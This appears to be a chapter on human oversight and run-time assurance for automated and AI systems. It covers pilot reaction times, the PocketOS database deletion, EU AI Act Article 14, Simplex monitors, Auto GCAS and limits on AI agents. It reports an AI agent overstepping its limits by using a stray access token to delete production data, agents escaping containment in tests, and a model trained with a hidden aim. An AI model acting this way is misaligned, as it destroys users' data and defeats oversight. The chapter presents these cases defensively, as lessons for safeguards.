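| Gradual change of pitch, 0.2 degrees per second | 21.2 to 85.1 seconds |

These times are much longer than those of Beringer and Harris's pilots, who were tested a year later and first reacted to an even faster roll in 1 to 5 seconds. They probably include more than the first reaction, because an unchecked roll of 6 degrees per second would pass 70 degrees in 11.8 seconds. Some pilots disconnected the autopilot immediately, while others overrode it by hand. Disconnecting is usually better if the autopilot has failed, because a pilot who overrides it has to keep working against it.

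The figures for the gradual change give a rough estimate of altitude loss. Suppose an aircraft flies level at 200 feet per second and its nose starts to drop by 0.2 degrees per second. If its path follows its nose and its speed stays the same, it loses about 0.35*t*² feet of altitude in *t* seconds. A pilot who takes 21.2 seconds loses about 160 feet, and one who takes 85.1 seconds loses about 2,500.

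| Starting height | Time to reach the ground | Height left after 21.2 seconds | Height left after 85.1 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 feet | 120 seconds | 4,840 feet | about 2,500 feet |
| 1,000 feet | 53 seconds | 840 feet | none |

At 5,000 feet even the slowest pilot has time to recover, but at 1,000 feet the aircraft would hit the ground half a minute before the slowest pilot responded. The real margins are smaller, because a descending aircraft speeds up and needs height to level off. Designers therefore can't assume that pilots who can take over in time during cruise can also do so on approach.

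Each part of the sum has a different remedy. A warning light shortens the detection delay, and an action that is safe whatever the cause eliminates the diagnosis time. If a person would still be too slow, the response has to be automatic or the designer has to delay the harm. Such a delay is often easy to add in software, as one company found after an accident.

### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car-rental companies use to manage bookings and customers. On 24 April 2026, an AI agent deleted PocketOS's production database, the one its customers were using. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the incident the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. It was working in a staging environment, a separate copy for trying out changes,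 when it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted the data, but that volume held the production data. The agent sent a single command using an access token it had found in an unrelated file, and Railway's system carried it out without asking for confirmation.

The deletion took nine seconds. Crane told Aquino (2026), in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business*, that he was watching at his computer but realised something was wrong when he started getting texts because systems were going down. He alerted Railway publicly within ten minutes. Even if he had recognised the command as dangerous, he would have had at most nine seconds to understand it and stop the agent. His review could have prevented the deletion only if the agent had been made to wait for it.

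The same deletion would have fitted the time budget if it had been made on Railway's website. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab explains for Railway that customers who deleted a volume on the website had 48 hours to undo it. Commands sent by a program, as the agent's was, took effect at once. Crane's ten minutes would have used less than half a per cent of the 48 hours. Railway knew of the difference before the PocketOS incident. After another customer lost a volume on 13 April, an employee replied in the support thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions on the website. Railway extended the window to deletions by program after the PocketOS incident (*Changelog #0288*, 2026).

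A 48-hour window helps only if somebody notices the deletion within it. Rental companies notice missing bookings within minutes, but an archive that staff open once a month could be permanently deleted before anybody looked for it. The delay may also prevent only the permanent loss, and not the disruption before the data is recovered. PocketOS went back to a three-month-old backup, and on the Saturday people arrived to collect cars from its customers, who had no record of the bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the data, as both companies confirmed to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*.

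When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. This explanation fits the events but is weak evidence of the cause, because the model wrote it afterwards in response to a question about a mistake, and it is another output, not a record of what happened inside the model. The command, the token and Railway's deletion rules are better evidence because people could check them independently.

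### What the EU asks of human overseers

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These include systems for certain sensitive uses, such as selecting job applicants, and some systems in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts. *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires providers to design such systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

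- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it so that they can detect and deal with anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware that they may rely on its output too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The law allows exceptions, for example in policing and border control, where EU or national law treats this requirement as disproportionate.

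These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for the sensitive uses in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in July. According to the law firm Steptoe, the postponement covers all the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, including Article 14. They will apply to the sensitive uses from 2 December 2027 and to products under EU safety law from 2 August 2028. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed the duties, attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states being slow to set up the bodies needed to assess compliance. It also weakened a separate duty on companies, which previously had to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of knowledge of AI and now have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge.

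The evidence supports some of the abilities in the list better than others. People can learn a system's limits if the limits are stable and somebody tells them about any changes. Detecting anomalies is harder, since people miss many failures when they have other work and when failures are rare. Being aware of over-reliance may not prevent it, because Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions stop people from following a decision aid's wrong advice. Aquino cites two more recent studies with similar findings. In one, from Wharton, people accepted an AI system's answers with little scrutiny, even when these were wrong. In the other, managers reviewed documents less carefully if they thought an "AI employee" had written them.

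A second person, like a second alarm, adds little if the same thing misleads both. Article 14 requires separate verification, which keeps one person from simply trusting the other, but the same blurred photograph could still mislead both.

A stop button needs a safe state to stop in, and the overseer must be able to reach that state before the harm occurs, as the 737 MAX and PocketOS cases illustrate. The article mentions the safe state but sets no response time or detection rate. However, it requires oversight to be effective and to suit the system's risks and level of autonomy, so a regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that a stop button meets both conditions. A provider could supply this evidence by inserting realistic failures during normal work, without telling the overseers when, and measuring the time from the start of each failure until the system is safe. If the slowest overseers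 do not make the system safe before the harm would occur, or miss the failure altogether, the button does not provide the oversight the article describes.

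## Limiting a system whose behaviour cannot be predicted

Suppose a water company has a learned program that sets the chlorine dose, and tests show that it sometimes gives very different doses for nearly identical readings. The company can narrow the program's inputs, for instance by running it only at the water temperatures where it behaved consistently in the tests. It can limit the outputs with a valve that cannot release more than a safe dose. It can look for evidence that doesn't depend on behaviour, such as proof that nobody has altered the program's files. Or it can decide not to use the program.

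Narrowing the inputs helps only if the company can recognise the conditions that cause trouble, and it does not help with a program that gives different outputs for the same input. Bounding the outputs works only if every output within the bounds is tolerable. A maximum dose prevents poisoning, but the valve also needs a minimum, because a dose of zero would leave germs in the water.

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, advise designers to ask first whether a simple controller would be good enough. If so, designers should use it instead of building a safety system around a complex one, because the extra parts can fail and give attackers more targets.

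### Using a component that nobody can verify

The computer scientist Lui Sha developed a method for cases where the complex component is worth having, and explains it with two sorting programs in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). Engineers have proved that the slow program sorts correctly, but the fast one is too complicated to verify. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list, but not add, delete or change any, and then check that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the final list is correct whatever the fast program does. For a list of 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while the slow program may need 499,500.

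Control commands are harder to check, because often nobody knows which command is correct. In Sha's Simplex architecture, a monitor checks whether a simple backup controller could still keep the machine safe after the command had taken effect. If it could, the monitor lets the command through, even if it is a poor one; otherwise the backup controller takes over. Sha gives the example of the Boeing 777, whose complex normal flight software should keep the aircraft within the conditions that a simpler second controller can handle. The second controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years.

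Engineers call these methods run-time assurance because they check safety while the machine is running. For drones, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) describes four parts that surround the complex part: an input manager that checks incoming data, a safety monitor, a switch, and a recovery function that returns the aircraft to a safe state. Designers must show that these four parts are reliable, but need not do so for the complex part.

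### When to switch

Suppose a complex controller drives a vehicle at *v* = 20 metres per second, and the fallback is to brake in a straight line. The brakes slow the vehicle by *a* = 5 metres per second every second, but take *τ* = 0.5 seconds to start working. The vehicle therefore needs a distance of

*d* = *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*) = 10 + 40 = 50 metres

to stop, and the monitor must switch at least 50 metres before an obstacle. At 30 metres per second, the distance rises to 105 metres.

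A vehicle 45 metres from a wall and travelling at 20 metres per second has not hit anything, but braking can no longer prevent a collision. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish the states that satisfy a safety rule now from the smaller set of states from which the machine can continue to satisfy it. The monitor has to keep the machine inside the smaller set.

Monitors check at intervals, so they also have to allow for what the complex controller might do before the next check. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the usual test, in which the monitor calculates what would happen if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the fallback then took over. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds and the vehicle can accelerate by 3 metres per second every second, the vehicle could cover another 2 metres and reach 20.3 metres per second before the next check. It would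 then need 51.4 metres to stop, so the monitor must switch to the fallback if it finds an obstacle closer than about 53.4 metres.

The designer also has to decide when the complex controller regains control. If it does so as soon as the vehicle is slow enough, it may accelerate at once and trigger the brakes again. Hobbs and colleagues describe a "latched" alternative, in which the fallback keeps control until a separate condition is met, such as a person's approval.

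### Flight tests and service

The best-known example in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. It continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it started a recovery immediately. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues describe a flight in May 2016 when a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves and 13 pilots.

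Avoiding unnecessary recoveries was as important as detecting danger. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably switch the system off after a single unnecessary recovery. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. The designers decided from the results that a recovery would not be a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment.

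Auto GCAS takes full control when it acts. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, tested a gentler system, Guardrails, on a modified F-16 in September 2024. It blends the pilot's command with that of a backup manoeuvre, a level turn away from danger:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command.

The weight λ is close to 0 when the aircraft is far from any limit and rises to 1 at the edge of the safe region. If the pilot commands a roll towards forbidden airspace at 30 degrees per second and the backup commands a roll away at 10, then with λ at 0.8 the aircraft rolls away at 2 degrees per second.

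Guardrails completed all 14 tests over five flights, although the pilots tried to break the limits. It kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet, and out of forbidden airspace. It let the aircraft exceed its g-force limits by fractions of a g because its model of the controls was too simple. When a pilot kept pushing towards the floor, the aircraft also bobbed as control shifted back and forth. Singletary heads a company that develops such systems, but the paper reports these problems.

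Both systems supervised human pilots. A monitor that does not rely on the controller's internals should work equally well with an AI controller, but there is less direct evidence of this. In *Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Based Aircraft Taxiing* (2020), a neural network guided an aircraft on the ground. The Assured Autonomy Tools Portal reports that when engineers simulated a defect in the network, the monitor intervened and kept the aircraft safe. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) tested a neural controller on small drones in place of spacecraft. The controller coped with real-world disturbances, but the safety filter still needed minor improvements to assure safety in every scenario.

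### What a predictable boundary achieves

A passenger in the braking vehicle may be unable to predict its route or speed, but can predict that it will not drive into a wall. The whole system is predictable in the way that matters most, even though one part is not. The Collins Aerospace slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) make the same point about learned components, which may still behave unexpectedly as long as the architecture prevents this from affecting safety.

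Because the guarantee does not depend on the complex part, engineers can replace that part without verifying the monitor again. Hobbs and colleagues describe an extreme case, a laboratory called the Robotarium that lets strangers submit programs over the internet to control its robots. Its staff don't have to read the programs, because a filter changes any command that would make two robots collide.

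Even the fallback does not need to be predictable if the monitor checks each fallback plan before relying on it. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) prove that this is safe and apply it to groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks that sometimes issue unsafe commands. If the fallback fails to produce a safe new plan, the aircraft follow the last plan that passed the check.

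### What the boundary depends on

The guarantee holds only if engineers can state the safe region, the monitor's sensors are sound, and the fallback works from every point at which the monitor might switch. If a monitor switches when it calculates that the vehicle is exactly 50 metres from a wall, small errors have serious effects:

| Error | Speed at the wall |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Sensor overstates the distance by 5 metres | 7 metres per second |
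| Brakes take 1 second to start working | 10 metres per second |
| Wet road halves the braking | 14 metres per second |

A designer can add a margin for sensor errors, but a larger margin makes the fallback take over more often. Independent sensors reduce the risk that one false reading causes a monitoring error. A bad reading can also make the fallback dangerous. For example, if an aircraft's navigation system has failed, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it must not act when a system it relies on has failed.

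A fallback also needs a safe state to reach. A car can stop, but an aeroplane has to keep flying, perhaps in a circle at a safe height. Several limits together can leave no safe state. Hobbs and colleagues describe a modular design that deals with the most urgent danger first, so an aircraft about to hit the ground might cross into forbidden airspace while pulling up. A person can act as the fallback only if they have enough time to take over.

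Finally, the complex part must not be able to interfere with the monitor or the fallback. Sha lists this protection among the properties engineers must verify. It is easy to overlook when all three run on the same computer.

### Limits for AI agents

A vehicle's safety can be expressed as a formula using a few measurable quantities, such as speed and distance. Nobody can write a similar formula for an agent that handles a company's email, because the same attachment may be harmless when sent to one person and a serious leak when sent to another. A monitor that could judge every message would probably need a language model, and so would be hard to predict too. It might also make the same mistakes as the agent. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together.

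Listing what an agent may do is easier than listing everything it must not do. Pan and colleagues recommend giving an agent instructions as careful as those for a junior employee, but restricting its access as if it were an untrusted program. Permissions and checks that the agent cannot waive should enforce the instructions.

Permissions work only if something outside the agent enforces them. Pan and colleagues point to reports of cybersecurity tests in which agents got past their containment or used an open network connection to affect real systems. These cases show that instructing an agent to stay inside a test environment is a poor substitute for closing the connection. They do not show how often agents escape in ordinary use, because the testers had reduced or disabled the usual safeguards. The PocketOS agent also used an access token to reach beyond its staging environment.

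Permissions that are harmless alone can be dangerous together. An agent that is allowed to read customer records and send email to anyone can leak the records. Passing work between agents adds another risk. In some hierarchies that Pan and colleagues mention, agents broke their authorisation rules more often as tasks passed through more agents, even when they completed more tasks.

Making actions reversible helps when a system's permissions turn out to be too wide. A 48-hour delay before permanent deletion would have protected PocketOS's data, but a company cannot take back an email once a stranger has read it. The company can hold outgoing emails for approval, though the person approving them has to notice the problem.

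A spending limit caps the damage from repeated small actions only if it applies to the total. An agent that may spend $50 on each purchase can still lose $50,000 in 1,000 purchases. With a limit of $200 a day, a fault that goes unnoticed for a month costs at most about $6,000. Hospital pumps that let patients give themselves painkillers have a similar limit, and Sha uses such a pump as an example of a safe device controlled by someone whose behaviour nobody can verify.

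| Limit | PocketOS deletion | Customer list emailed to a stranger | 1,000 unwanted purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | Prevented, if every token within reach is narrow | Prevented, if the agent can write only to approved addresses | Prevented, if the agent cannot pay |
| Reversible actions | Data recoverable for 48 hours | No help once the stranger has read it | Some refunds |
| Spending limit | No help | No help | Loss capped |

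Narrow permissions are the best place to start, because they are the only one of these limits that can prevent all three kinds of harm. But they also reduce the agent's usefulness the most. For example, an agent can't do the shopping without permission to pay. A company that needs the agent to pay, delete or publish should therefore add a limit suited to that action.

### What safety standards allow

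IEC 61508 is the basic international standard for control systems whose failure could hurt people. It sets four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 4 the strictest. *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (Braband and Schäbe, 2020) explains that the standard lists AI as a method of correcting faults and does not recommend it for SIL 2 or higher. The standard treats systems that reconfigure themselves after a fault the same way, because their reaction would be hard to predict.

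Braband and Schäbe argue that this leaves open whether AI may handle ordinary control. In their view, the standard requires predictable behaviour, but statistical predictability can be enough. An assessor would estimate how often the AI gives a wrong answer and count this towards the rate of dangerous failures that the SIL allows.

SIL 3 allows a system in continuous use less than one dangerous failure in 10 million hours. If the AI is allowed half of that and makes one decision a second, it may make only one dangerous mistake in 72 billion decisions. As with aircraft, experience in service is unlikely to prove such a low rate. Braband and Schäbe give 300 million failure-free hours as the minimum for SIL 4. They conclude that assessors have to analyse the model itself, and warn that this gets harder as models become more flexible.

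Newer guidance from ASTM accepts run-time assurance in place of, or in addition to, proof in advance that a complex function is reliable. The designer instead has to find the range of conditions in which the monitor can detect a danger and a recovery function can deal with it. The standard explicitly includes machine learning, and lets companies upgrade the complex function after certification with fewer changes to the approval. However, it is a method for designers and does not itself grant approval. When ASTM wrote it, aviation authorities had no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with complex functions.

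*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a broader approach for the US Department of Defense. Developers would have to support each claim about a system with evidence, state the conditions under which the claim holds, and keep checking it after deployment. The framework aims to keep risk acceptable rather than eliminate it. It also brings separate reviews together, because each can miss problems that involve more than one area. For example, a security team might look only for ordinary software flaws and a safety board only at a robot's mechanics, and both might overlook a doctored sensor input that makes the robot move dangerously.

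These approaches leave much to judgement. Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) note that it is hard to assess how well monitoring and testing work on nondeterministic systems, so two assessors may reasonably disagree about the same evidence.

### Hashes and signatures

Output testing cannot feasibly reveal some planted behaviours, so an owner worried about tampering needs evidence about the files themselves.

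A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, often 256 bits long. Changing a single weight in a model gives a completely different hash, and with a secure function nobody can feasibly make a second file with the same hash. A company that records a model's hash at approval can recalculate it before each use. This would reveal even a change that takes effect only after a rare sequence of inputs. Harmless changes, such as saving the same weights in another file format, also produce a different hash.

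An attacker who can replace the file may also be able to replace the recorded hash. To prevent this, the developer digitally signs the hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. However, an attacker who steals the private key can also produce valid signatures. Stuxnet included drivers signed with keys stolen from two hardware companies.

A matching hash or valid signature shows that the file is the one somebody recorded or signed, but not that it was sound at the time. A model that had learned a planted behaviour from the developer's training data would still pass the check. A hash of the weights also does not cover the software around them, so it would not have revealed the Claude bugs of 2025.

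A customer who uses a model online cannot calculate the hash, and a dishonest provider could send her the hash of one model while running another. Some chips can sign a report of the software they have loaded, which would give her better evidence. She would then have to trust the chip's maker and know which software to expect.

### Inspecting the internals

Engineers can read the code of a simple fallback, trace each part to a requirement, and sometimes prove that it works. These methods are much less informative for a neural network. Collins Aerospace points out that nothing in the code of a learned component can be traced to what its designers intended. Aviation engineers also normally check that their tests exercise every part of a program. But a network runs the same few lines of code for almost every input, so a single test can exercise all of them and reveal nothing about the behaviour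 stored in the weights.

Researchers can still learn something from a network's weights and hidden states. They can train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognise the pattern of activity that accompanies a known kind of misbehaviour, and use it as an extra alarm. In an experiment that Anthropic published in 2025, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found the aim. The fourth, which could only send prompts to the model, did not. Because the successful teams also had the training data, it is hard to say how much the internals contributed. All four teams also knew to look for a problem, unlike most people who install a model.

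The written reasoning that many models produce is easier to read, but Pan and colleagues warn that it may not reflect the process that produced the answer, even when the answer is correct.

Inspecting a model is most useful when it finds a problem. A probe that detects one kind of deception may miss another, and nobody can yet examine a large model thoroughly enough to rule out every harmful behaviour. A company that inspects a model and finds nothing wrong should therefore leave the model's permissions and spending limits unchanged.
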